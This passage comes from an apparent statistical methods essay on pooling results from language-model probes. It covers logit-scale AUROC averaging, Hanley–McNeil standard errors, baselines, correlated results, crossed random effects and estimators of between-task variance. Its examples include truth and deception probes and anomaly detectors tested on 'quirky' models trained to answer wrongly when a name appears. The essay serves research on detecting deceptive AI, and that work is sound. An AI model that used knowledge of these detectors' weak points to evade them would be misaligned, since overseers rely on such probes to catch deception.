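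The original scale sometimes fits the data better than the logit, as in a case study by van Klaveren and colleagues that Snell and colleagues cite. Snell and colleagues still recommend the logit as a default, partly because a handful of results is too few to show which scale fits. Medical reviews use the logit too. For example, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Predictive Performance*, which covers models of stroke and bleeding risk in patients with kidney disease, pools logits and converts the averages back to C-statistics.

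Probe results can be harder to pool than medical ones because many are close to perfect. In the anomaly detection results of Mallen and colleagues, the detector built on linear discriminant analysis has an AUROC of 1, as rounded in the paper, on five of eleven datasets. The logit of 1 is infinite, so an analyst could cap such scores at 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of examples in the smaller class. With n = 500, the cap is 0.999, and the mean of the eleven logits converts back to an AUROC of 0.995. Raising the cap to 0.9999 changes that AUROC to 0.998. A meta-analysis should therefore report how much its results depend on the cap.

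Both figures are well above the plain mean of 0.95 because an average taken on the logit scale and then converted back describes a typical task (the median, if the logits are normally distributed), not the mean AUROC. This detector's median score across datasets was 0.999. The logits also fall into the same two groups as the raw scores, so a normal distribution fits poorly on either scale.

### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

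With 500 positive and 500 negative examples, an AUROC averages over 250,000 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because one badly scored positive example can lose to hundreds of negatives at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that allows for this:

SE(A) = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}.

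Here A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of positive examples and n₀ the number of negative ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. A researcher who has all the scores can estimate both directly. Anyone who has only the published AUROC can use the approximations

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A),

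which are exact if the scores in each class follow exponential distributions. They often work well for other distributions too. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 109 CT scans, of which 51 were abnormal, and achieved an AUROC of 0.893. The direct method gives a standard error of 0.032, and the approximations give 0.033.

For an AUROC of 0.80 with 500 examples in each class, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The sum in square brackets is

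0.16 + 499 × 0.0267 + 499 × 0.0711 ≈ 48.95.

Dividing by 250,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.014. Dividing the standard error by A(1 − A), which is 0.16 here, converts it to about 0.087 on the logit scale. The 95% confidence interval, converted back from the logit scale, runs from 0.771 to 0.826.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of AUROC, again with 500 examples in each class.

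| AUROC | Standard error | Standard error on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.074 |
| 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.087 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.320 |

The standard error depends on the AUROC itself, which makes funnel plots harder to interpret, and the direction of this dependence reverses between the raw and logit scales. In a common-effect analysis of raw AUROCs, a score of 0.99 would get more than 30 times the weight of a score of 0.60, but on the logit scale it would get about a twentieth as much weight as the 0.60. A random-effects analysis reduces both imbalances.

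Small test sets cause a further problem when the AUROC is close to 1. With 50 examples in each class and an AUROC of 0.99, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.97 to 1.01, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting back gives 0.93 to 0.999. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) note in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* that many methods for calculating these intervals perform poorly when the AUROC is large or the sample is small.

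The standard error depends on the balance of the classes as well as the total number of examples. A test set with 50 positives and 950 negatives also has 1,000 examples, but at an AUROC of 0.80 its standard error is 0.038, nearly three times as large as with equal classes. With 950 positives and 50 negatives, the formula gives 0.025, because the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ treat the two classes differently. Debray and colleagues use a variant by Newcombe that replaces both n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 with their average, which gives 0.032 in either case. They applied it to a study of a model that predicts death after heart surgery, which reported a C-statistic of 0.67 for 933 patients, 90 of whom died, but no standard error. The logit of that C-statistic is 0.708, and the variant gives it a standard error of 0.134.

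If a paper reports a 95% confidence interval, Debray and colleagues prefer to calculate the standard error from it. They take the logits of the two limits and divide the difference by 3.92, which is twice 1.96. Rounding the limits can make the result inaccurate. The interval from 0.771 to 0.826 gives the correct standard error of 0.087, but the same interval rounded to 0.77 and 0.83 gives 0.096.

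### Variation that the formula leaves out

This standard error describes how much the score would vary if the same probe were tested on fresh examples. Repeating the whole experiment would also involve training a new probe, perhaps with a different random seed, training examples and prompt template. Each of these can change the score, and, as with label errors, a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation.

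Some probing methods, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), can reach different solutions depending on the seed. Mallen and colleagues, who tested CCS as one of two largely unsupervised methods, therefore ran it ten times for each probe and kept the run that best met the method's own criterion, which doesn't use labels.

The prompt template can matter much more. Mallen and colleagues used one template per dataset in most experiments, but on Mistral 7B they also tried a mixture of ten or more. CCS recovered 67% of the performance gap with the single template and −1% with the mixture. Going by the floors and ceilings in the paper, its average AUROC fell from about 0.82 to 0.56, a drop almost 20 times the standard error of 0.014 calculated above. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83% of the gap.

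Researchers can measure such variation with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data with replacement and recalculates the result for each one. Snell and colleagues obtained their standard errors for QRISK2 this way. Redrawing only the test examples estimates the same quantity as the formula, without its assumptions about the distribution of scores. To include variation from the choice of training data, researchers also redraw the training examples and refit the probe each time. If the test set contains several replies to each prompt, it is better to redraw each prompt with all its replies, since replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. None of this need take much compute for a linear probe, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a bootstrap can reuse stored activations.

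For seeds, repeated runs are simpler. If R runs share a test set and their AUROCs have a standard deviation of s_run, the standard error of their average is

√(s_test² + s_run² / R),

where s_test is the sampling error from the test set. Suppose that five runs score 0.76, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.84. Their average is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.029. With a test error of 0.014, the standard error is 0.019 for the average of all five and 0.032 for a single run. A paper that reports one run with a standard error of 0.014 therefore understates its uncertainty by more than half. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s_run, but it's still better than assuming zero.

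Whether the uncertainty should include variation between prompt templates depends on the estimand. It should if the question is how well a probe works on a kind of task, since the template is then an arbitrary choice, but not if the question is about one fixed wording. When each paper reports results for only one template, this variation ends up in τ and looks like a difference between tasks. A standard error based on the test set alone also shrinks as test sets grow, which raises I² even if the tasks differ no more than before.

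### Gains over a baseline and shares of a gap

An AUROC of 0.80 is impressive if simple methods score 0.55 and disappointing if they score 0.79. Many papers therefore report the gain over a baseline, which is just a difference between two AUROCs or two logits. The standard error of a difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two estimates. Two detectors tested on the same examples usually find the same ones difficult, so r is positive. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate r for two diagnostic methods applied to the same patients. If both standard errors are 0.014, the gain has a standard error of 0.020 when r is 0 and 0.009 when r is 0.8. Papers rarely report r, so the analyst often has to guess it or ask for the original scores.

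The performance gap recovered goes a step further by dividing the gain by the largest gain that seems possible:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The 75% that Mallen and colleagues reported is this ratio, with the probe trained on Bob's labels as the floor and the one trained on correct labels as the ceiling. A value of 0 means no improvement on the floor, and 1 means reaching the ceiling. The ratio is appealing for pooling because it appears to put easy and hard datasets on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close together.

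For the capitals dataset, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, a gap of only 0.04, so a change of 0.01 in AUROC moves the ratio by 0.25. CCS has a ratio of −6.68 on this dataset, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.62. That AUROC is poor but wouldn't stand out in a table. The problem is worse for the authors dataset, where the floor and ceiling are both 0.64 to two decimal places. CCS has a ratio of −14.59 there, while a difference-in-means probe has one of 5.38, as if it had recovered more than five times the gap.

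These two datasets decide the outcome if one averages the ratios.

| Probe | Published average | Mean of the 11 ratios | Median of the 11 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CCS | 0.54 | −1.46 | 0.52 |

The means would rank difference in means above logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best method in the paper, and the whole advantage comes from a dataset with no measurable gap. Mallen and colleagues knew of the problem. For the published figures, they averaged the AUROCs, floors and ceilings over the datasets and then calculated a single ratio.

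Their solution works because it changes the weights. If gᵢ is the gap on dataset i and rᵢ is the ratio, the ratio of the averages equals

Σ gᵢrᵢ / Σ gᵢ.

Each dataset counts in proportion to its gap, so squaring, with a gap of 0.56, counts nearly five times as much as modular addition, with a gap of 0.12. The capitals dataset has little influence and the authors dataset has almost none. The published figure of 75% is therefore not the share that a probe recovers on a typical dataset.

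The ratios would be a poor effect size even if each had a correct standard error. Suppose the true share is one half, and the AUROC, floor and ceiling are independent with standard errors of 0.01. The ratio's standard error is then about 0.04 when the gap between floor and ceiling is 0.34, the paper's average, and about 0.31 when the gap is 0.04. These standard errors are approximate, and the approximation fails as the gap approaches zero. It is safer to pool the logit AUROCs, keep the floors and ceilings as separate data, and calculate a share only from the pooled values.

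### Baselines that make scores comparable

Researchers have proposed several kinds of floor, and a floor is useful only if it helps answer a clear question. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe could have memorised its labels. The researcher gives each word or item a random label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels and tests it on new sentences that contain the same items. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each item's label. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. For a truth probe, one could give each city a random label and test on new statements about the same cities. A low score on the control task makes memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the probe ignores superficial features of the wording.

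A random probe is a still simpler control. CCS finds a direction in the activations but not which end means "true", so researchers use some labelled examples to choose the sign. That choice alone can lift a random direction above chance. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights, reversed any that scored below 0.5 on Alice's easy examples, and tested them all on Bob's hard ones. Reasonable scores were fairly common.

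One can also keep the probe and randomise the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on networks of the same design with random weights. In the second, probes identified parts of speech. Only the middle layers had a significant advantage over random networks, and it was much smaller than the advantage over a simple baseline.

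The third comparison predicted the coordinates of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the later layers. They measured R², the share of variance that the probe explains. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random ones, so the network had learned something about geography in its later layers, but much of the score was already available from the embeddings.

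The paper expresses such advantages in standard deviations of the random networks' scores. The final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, and the embeddings were about 100 above guessing. These numbers suit a significance test but not a meta-analysis, because they depend on both the size of the advantage and how much the random scores vary. The p-values are also unsuitable, because with 100 random networks the smallest possible value is about 0.01, however good the probe is. For pooling, a paper should report the random networks' average score so that an analyst can calculate the gain.

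Comparison with random networks measures what training added, but measuring what the probe adds to the text itself requires a different baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) defines the floor as the best score that a stated set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling as the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is the share of the difference between them, called the headroom, that the probe recovers. The formula has the same form as the performance gap recovered, but the two floors mean different things, so the two measures don't belong in one pool.

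Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do random-effects meta-analysis, a task for which one can calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. Each model received the results of several studies and had to estimate the average effect without being given τ. Garg then used a probe to predict the total precision of the studies, which depends on τ, from the model's activations. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The data had become less informative, but the model used the remaining information about as well as before, with the probe recovering 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it.

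Garg estimated floors for published probes of language models using classifiers given only surface features of the input, mostly short sequences of letters or words.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another | Accuracy | 0.97 to 0.99 | Little room above the floor |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | Up to 0.97 |
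| Age, gender, education and social status of a chatbot's user | Accuracy | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |

The truth probes show why the raw score is not enough. A score of 0.97 is almost no evidence about the model when the wording of the numbers reveals the answer, but it is strong evidence when the probe is tested on a new subject where the text classifier can only guess. On the translations, the probe recovered 94% of the headroom. The results for user attributes are ambiguous because the conversations in that dataset were role-played to reveal the attributes, so a high score from the text classifier doesn't rule out that the model also represents them.

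Normalised scores can mislead when the estimates behind them are poor. If a probe scores 0.80, the floor is 0.50 and the true ceiling is 1, the probe recovers 60% of the headroom. Underestimating the ceiling as 0.90 would raise that figure to 75%. Garg could not estimate ceilings for most of the published language-model probes and set them to 1, which can only make the shares too low. The ratio also has the weakness seen with the capitals dataset. With a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, half the headroom is only one percentage point. In such cases, Garg compares the raw scores with the floor.

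A meta-analysis of deception probes could use the floor more simply by recording, for each dataset, the AUROC of a classifier that sees only the text, and subtracting the logit of that AUROC from the logit of the probe's AUROC. The difference stays finite when the floor is high, but it is comparable between papers only if they all use the same kind of text classifier. Where no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several, each with more information than the last. For a deception dataset, the first might use only the length of the reply, the second might add how often each word appears in it, and the third might add the prompt.

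## Results that share models, datasets or code

The pooling formulas described so far treat every result as separate evidence, but probe results share too many models and datasets to be independent. Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of probe on 96 quirky models. A single transfer experiment can yield 672 results, or about 19,000 counting the probes on every layer, but they all come from eight base models and 12 datasets.

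The models and datasets are even less varied than those numbers suggest. Six of the base models are Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data. Three of the datasets (on capitals, hemispheres and populations) draw on one table of world cities. The five arithmetic datasets use the same rule for Bob and the same procedure for generating wrong answers. The 12 datasets therefore come from six sources.

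Separate papers also overlap. Johnston and colleagues reported results for ten of the same datasets and one of the same base models, and the two papers share an author. Papers that reuse code can also share its errors. For example, the apparent mistake in the released code for the Apollo probe would affect the detection rate in every paper that copied that code.

Treating results that share models, datasets or code as independent usually makes the standard error far too small. It can also shift the average, because a dataset with 50 results counts for much more than a dataset with two.

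### The effective number of results

Suppose that k results all have variance v and that every pair of them has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k,

whereas n independent results would give v/n. Setting the two equal shows that the k results are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number equals k when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ it stays below 1/ρ, however many results there are.

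Johnston and colleagues compared anomaly detectors' scores across datasets and layers and published the correlations, which can be used in this formula. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours. It correlated at 0.99 with a count of the sparse autoencoder features that an input activates but no trusted input did. Its correlation was only 0.60 with a detector based on attribution, which estimates influence on the answer.

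| Correlation | Worth of two results | Worth of seven results | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.67 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Seven results with a correlation of 0.97 count as about 1.03 independent results. Attribution adds more information, and Johnston and colleagues found cases where it did modestly better than chance while activations did not, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve performance.

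Using the published correlations this way is an approximation. The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of results that share a dataset, but the paper reports correlations for only three pairs. Each of its data points is one dataset at one layer, so the points are not independent. A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in the detectors' average scores.

The anomaly detection scores of Mallen and colleagues are also correlated across methods. Over their 11 datasets, the correlation is 0.97 between detectors built on logistic regression and on linear discriminant analysis, and 0.90 between those built on logistic regression and on CCS. Averaging over base models may have raised both figures by smoothing out differences within each model.

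Evaluations that use language models as judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times. For the most consistent model, the ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and the paper extrapolates that 20 would be equivalent to 1.123.

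### Why more probes cannot replace more datasets

The same reasoning shows where an extra experiment is most useful. Suppose that true effects vary between datasets with standard deviation σ_b, and between probes on the same dataset with standard deviation σ_w. With m datasets and k probes on each, and ignoring sampling error, the variance of the overall average is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

Adding probes reduces only the second term, so σ_b²/m remains however many are used. The next table gives the standard error of the average when σ_b is 0.15 and σ_w is 0.05 in AUROC. These values imply a correlation of 0.90 between probes on the same dataset.

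| Datasets | Probes per dataset | Results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.046 |
| 12 | 7 | 84 | 0.044 |
| 12 | 700 | 8,400 | 0.043 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.032 |

Adding twelve datasets with one probe each helps far more than adding thousands of probes. An analyst who treated the 84 results in the second row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.017, less than half the correct value. Adding layers is like adding probes, because it does not add datasets. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about benchmarks where a model answers each problem many times. In its example, 256 samples per problem provide about as much information as two independent observations, so it recommends using computing power on new problems.

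New datasets help less if they closely resemble the old ones. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues' detectors did well on all five arithmetic datasets and poorly on the other five, so a sixth arithmetic dataset would probably add little evidence about the other subjects. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the number of labels in a benchmark can overstate or understate its number of independent signals. By its measure, the 14 disciplines of MMLU-Pro behave like about 1.1 independent signals, while BigCodeBench, which has a single label, behaves like 29.

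High correlations do help when researchers compare two probes on the same datasets, because differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out. In the example with 12 datasets, the difference between two probes has a standard error of only 0.020. A paper can therefore provide good evidence that one probe is better than another even if it provides poor evidence of how well either will work elsewhere.

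### From one result per dataset to a multilevel model

The simplest remedy is to keep one result per dataset, by choosing a method and layer in advance or by averaging. Choosing the best result afterwards would inflate the pooled average. *The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults*, a medical meta-analysis, rejects selection and averaging because they lose information. For probes with correlations near 0.97, the loss is small when estimating average performance, but the analyst can no longer compare methods.

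A multilevel model keeps all the results and divides the variation between levels. Viechtbauer (2024), who wrote the metafor package, gives its standard form:

yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

This is the random-effects model with one more term. For probes, yᵢⱼ is result j on dataset i, sᵢ is the dataset's departure from μ, and uᵢⱼ is the further departure of this particular result. If sᵢ has variance σ₁² and uᵢⱼ has variance σ₂², the true effects of two results on the same dataset have correlation

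ρ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The analyst can therefore estimate ρ from the data along with the average.

A worked example in the metafor package shows how much this can matter. The example, *Konstantopoulos (2011)*, is named after the paper it follows. It covers 56 studies, conducted in 11 school districts, which compared a calendar of shorter, more frequent holidays with the traditional one. The effect size is the difference in pupils' achievement, in standard deviations.

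| Model | Average effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 independent studies | 0.128 | 0.044 | 0.042 to 0.214 |
| Studies within districts | 0.185 | 0.085 | 0.019 to 0.350 |
| Districts only | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.020 to 0.372 |

Accounting for which studies share a district nearly doubles the standard error. The estimated ρ is 0.665, so studies in the same district tended to have similar effects. The average effect rises because the multilevel model gives districts more equal weight. One district with 11 studies had a mean effect of −0.08, while another with three had a mean of 0.82.

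The model in the last row of the table leaves out uᵢⱼ, which is a common mistake according to the example. It therefore assumes that all studies in a district have the same true effect. The omission makes little difference here because ρ is already high, but it could matter a lot elsewhere.

The example also includes a warning that these models assume independent sampling errors. The errors of two probes tested on the same questions aren't independent, so the analyst has to supply their covariance. It equals r times the product of the two standard errors, where r is the correlation from the formula for gains over a baseline. A bootstrap that scores all the probes on the same resampled questions would estimate the covariance.

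### Crossed effects for datasets, models and methods

The school studies fit neatly inside districts, whereas probe results belong to several groups at once. A score for CCS on Mistral's answers about cities shares a dataset with some results, a base model with others and a method with others again. Crossed random effects give each of these its own term:

y = μ + dataset + model + method + (dataset × model) + u + e.

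The dataset × model interaction allows a dataset to be hard for one model and easy for another. Other interactions can be included if there are enough data to estimate them. The variance of the average has a separate part for each term. The dataset part shrinks only with more datasets, the model part only with more models, and the method part only with more methods.

Some terms can be fixed rather than random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of ratings by language models, recommends treating models as random for conclusions about competent models in general, and as fixed when only a specific set matters. The same rule suits probing methods, since a developer who has already chosen logistic regression needs the average for that method rather than for a population of methods.

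Eight base models are a small sample for estimating the variation between models, especially when six are closely related. An analyst could add a term for the model family. Ancestry does seem to be detectable, since *PhyloLM* (2024) correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral models by comparing them with tools from genetics.

Features that never vary within a set of experiments are a harder problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averaging within a design reduces, from the effects of fixed choices, which only comparing several designs can reveal. All 96 quirky models learned to give wrong answers in response to a name, so testing more names or more arithmetic would not show how well probes work on models that learned to mislead in some other way.

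### Sparse crossing and the Holmes review

A crossed model can separate the effects of models and tasks only if researchers have tested enough combinations of the two, as three of the datasets used by Johnston and colleagues illustrate.

| Average AUROC of anomaly detectors | Addition | Population | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

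Mistral has a higher average score than Llama over all ten datasets. But if one paper had tested only Llama on addition (0.93) and another only Mistral on sentiment (0.49), anomalies would have seemed much easier to detect in Llama. With only those two scores, no statistical method could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

Adding one more combination of model and task would help only if the two did not interact. Given Llama's and Mistral's scores on addition and Mistral's score on Population, a statistical model without an interaction term would predict about 0.98 for Llama on Population, but the actual score is 0.49.

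The probing literature has many such gaps. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 studies published between 2015 and August 2023 that probed what language models know about grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Together the studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, or more than 46,000 possible combinations. They tested only three models on more than 20% of the tasks, including BERT on 72% and RoBERTa on 42%. They tested just 23% of the models on the most popular task, identifying parts of speech.

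The gaps are systematic. Larger and newer models such as Pythia and Llama-2 were almost entirely missing, and studies that introduced new probing methods used only 24 models and 36 tasks in total. If researchers mostly test new models on new tasks, a crossed model cannot easily separate progress in models from a change in tasks. The estimates then depend on the few model-task combinations that link the groups and on the assumption that interactions are small.

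Waldis and colleagues ran many of the missing combinations themselves. Their Holmes benchmark tests 59 models on 208 datasets with the same kind of linear probe. They also made a shorter version that needs about 3% of the computation and still ranks the models with high precision. A similar grid for truth and deception probes would be smaller. Even without a full grid, including a few widely used models and datasets in every new paper would connect its results to earlier ones.

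### Robust variance estimation

A multilevel model gives the right standard error only if its assumptions about dependence are roughly right. Robust variance estimation relies less on those assumptions. The analyst groups related results into clusters, computes a weighted average as before, and estimates its variance from how far the results fall from that average:

Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼrᵢⱼ)² / (Σwᵢⱼ)².

Here rᵢⱼ is the difference between result i in cluster j and the average, and wᵢⱼ is its weight. The formula allows for dependence by adding the differences within a cluster before squaring them. Suppose two results with equal weights are both 0.1 above the average. In separate clusters they would contribute 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to the numerator, but in the same cluster they contribute 0.2² = 0.04. If one were 0.1 above the average and the other 0.1 below, they would contribute nothing in the same cluster.

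The method does not require the true correlations within clusters, as *The impacts of hydropower on freshwater macroinvertebrate richness* notes when explaining why it uses the method. Analysts often assume a correlation, commonly 0.8, to choose the weights, and then check whether other values change the result. They also need enough independent clusters. The mindfulness meta-analysis warns that p-values from the method are unreliable with fewer than four degrees of freedom, even after a small-sample correction. Grouping the 12 datasets of Mallen and colleagues by source gives six clusters and therefore at most five degrees of freedom, and fewer if the arithmetic datasets have most of the weight.

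The choice of cluster matters as much as the variance formula. *The role of gender in early childcare practices* uses robust variance estimation partly because several of its studies analyse the same national surveys. But it clusters results by study, which does not account for dependence between studies that share a survey. Probe papers that share datasets would pose the same problem, so clustering by dataset seems better than clustering by paper.

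Clustering results by dataset is imperfect because results on different datasets may still share a base model. One option is to combine a multilevel model with robust standard errors, as *The effect of restorative justice interventions for young people* plans to do. This protocol for a review of youth offending expects dependence within reports and between reports from the same research group. For probes, an analyst could fit crossed effects for datasets and base models, calculate robust standard errors once clustered by dataset and once by base model, and use the larger standard error.

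### A completed example from research on human lies

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that uses a crossed model to pool results on software that classifies people's written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. It excluded deception by language models, so it does not fill the gap for deception probes, but its data have a similar structure, with many classifiers per paper and heavy reuse of datasets.

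The team found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. They pooled the 3,653 classifiers for which they had the accuracy and the other details they needed. These came from 161 reports and 97 datasets. They converted each accuracy to the logit scale and included random effects for the report and the dataset. They also adjusted for class balance, so the average refers to test sets with equal numbers of true and false statements.

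The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. On the logit scale, the estimated variance was 0.29 between datasets and 0.55 between reports. Dividing their sum by the squared standard error of the average, 0.084², gives about 120, so the average of the 3,653 classifiers is about as precise as an average of 120 independent results. Treating all the classifiers as independent would have narrowed the interval to roughly 73.9% to 75.0%.

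Going by the estimated variances, results one standard deviation above the average would have a true accuracy of about 88%, so the average does not establish the ceiling of 70–75% that Loconte and colleagues infer from it. They base that interpretation partly on the similar averages reached by methods that rely on human coding of statements. Some of the high scores may reflect flaws in the datasets, such as genuine and fake reviews that came from different websites.

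The analysis has no separate effect for each result, the omission that the metafor example warns about. It therefore assumes that two classifiers tested on the same dataset in the same report have the same true accuracy unless they differ in a recorded feature. This probably has little effect on the overall average, but the standard errors for comparisons between methods look too small. For example, neural networks have an estimated advantage of 0.03 over simpler statistical models on the logit scale, with a standard error of only 0.005.

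Sparse crossing caused a more visible problem. When the team added features of the datasets and methods to the model, it predicted an accuracy of 12.8% for datasets whose labels came from unreliable indirect evidence, whereas guessing would give 50%. Almost all of these datasets consisted of material found online, and Loconte and colleagues caution that the model could not fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The estimated variance between datasets also rose from 0.29 to 2.73, although adding explanatory features would normally reduce it.

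The team also acknowledges that short conference papers often omitted details, which the coders had to infer, and that it did not test for publication bias. Only 24% of the 6,136 classifiers were tested on a dataset other than the one used for training. In the pooled analysis, accuracy in these tests was 4.7 percentage points lower than in cross-validation within one dataset.

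## Measuring how much results differ between tasks

Every random-effects model described so far requires the analyst to estimate how much the true effects vary. Meta-analysts use three related statistics for this: Cochran's Q, I² and τ². The examples below use one result per task, which avoids most of the dependence between results.

### Cochran's Q and I²

Cochran's Q compares the observed differences between results with what sampling error alone would produce:

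Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

Here yᵢ is result i, wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² is its inverse-variance weight and ȳ is the common-effect average. Each term is the squared distance between a result and the average, measured in standard errors. If all k tasks had the same true effect, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with a mean of k − 1, so an analyst can also use it to test for heterogeneity.

In the invented example with three tasks, the AUROCs were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The common-effect average is 0.907, and the three terms of Q are 18.4, 28.7 and 41.3, which add up to 88.4. Sampling error alone would give a Q of about 2.

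Q tends to increase with the number of tasks, so it can't be compared between a pool of three and a pool of thirty. I² corrects for this:

I² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / Q).

It estimates the share of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity. In the example it is 86.4/88.4, or 98%.

I² is unreliable when there are few results. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* considers pools of seven studies, the median size in one survey of Cochrane reviews. With no true heterogeneity, I² is 12% on average, because chance can raise it but it cannot fall below zero. When heterogeneity truly accounts for 80% of the variance, I² can be 28 percentage points too low on average.

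### Two ways to estimate τ

A widely used estimator of τ², by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from Q:

τ² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)).

The numerator is the part of Q that sampling error does not explain, and the denominator converts it into the squared units of the effect size. In the example the denominator is 5,000, so τ² is 86.4/5,000 = 0.0173 and τ is 0.13.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. It looks for the τ² that makes the observed results most likely, with a correction for estimating the average from the same data. There is usually no direct formula. The software starts with a guess, calculates the random-effects weights wᵢ = 1/(τ² + sᵢ²) and the average μ̂, and then updates the guess:

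τ² = Σwᵢ²[(yᵢ − μ̂)² − sᵢ²] / Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ.

It repeats these steps until the value stops changing, and sets any negative result to zero. For the three tasks, it gives a τ of 0.147. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate is lower because it uses the common-effect weights, which give task A 76% of the total weight.

If all the standard errors are equal, both methods give the sample variance of the results minus the squared standard error. The choice between them therefore matters little for probes tested on datasets of similar size and difficulty. It matters more on the logit scale when some scores are close to 1, because their standard errors are much larger.

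*Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (2015) compares 16 estimators of τ² using earlier simulations. It favours REML for continuous data and the Paule–Mandel method for both continuous and yes-or-no data. The Paule–Mandel method picks the τ² at which Q, recalculated with random-effects weights, equals k − 1. DerSimonian–Laird is still the default in much software, although *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial from 2026, warns that it tends to underestimate τ² when there are fewer than about ten studies or the heterogeneity is large. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* notes that REML's repeated updating occasionally fails to settle on a value.

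### How little a few tasks reveal about τ

No estimator can make up for a shortage of tasks. The 2015 comparison recommends the Q-profile method for confidence intervals for τ². The interval contains every value of τ² for which the recalculated Q is neither surprisingly large nor small. When sampling error is negligible, it reduces to the textbook interval for a variance. In that case, an estimated τ of 0.50 on the logit scale has the following ranges.

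| Number of tasks | 95% confidence interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 to 3.14 |
| 5 | 0.30 to 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.38 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.62 |

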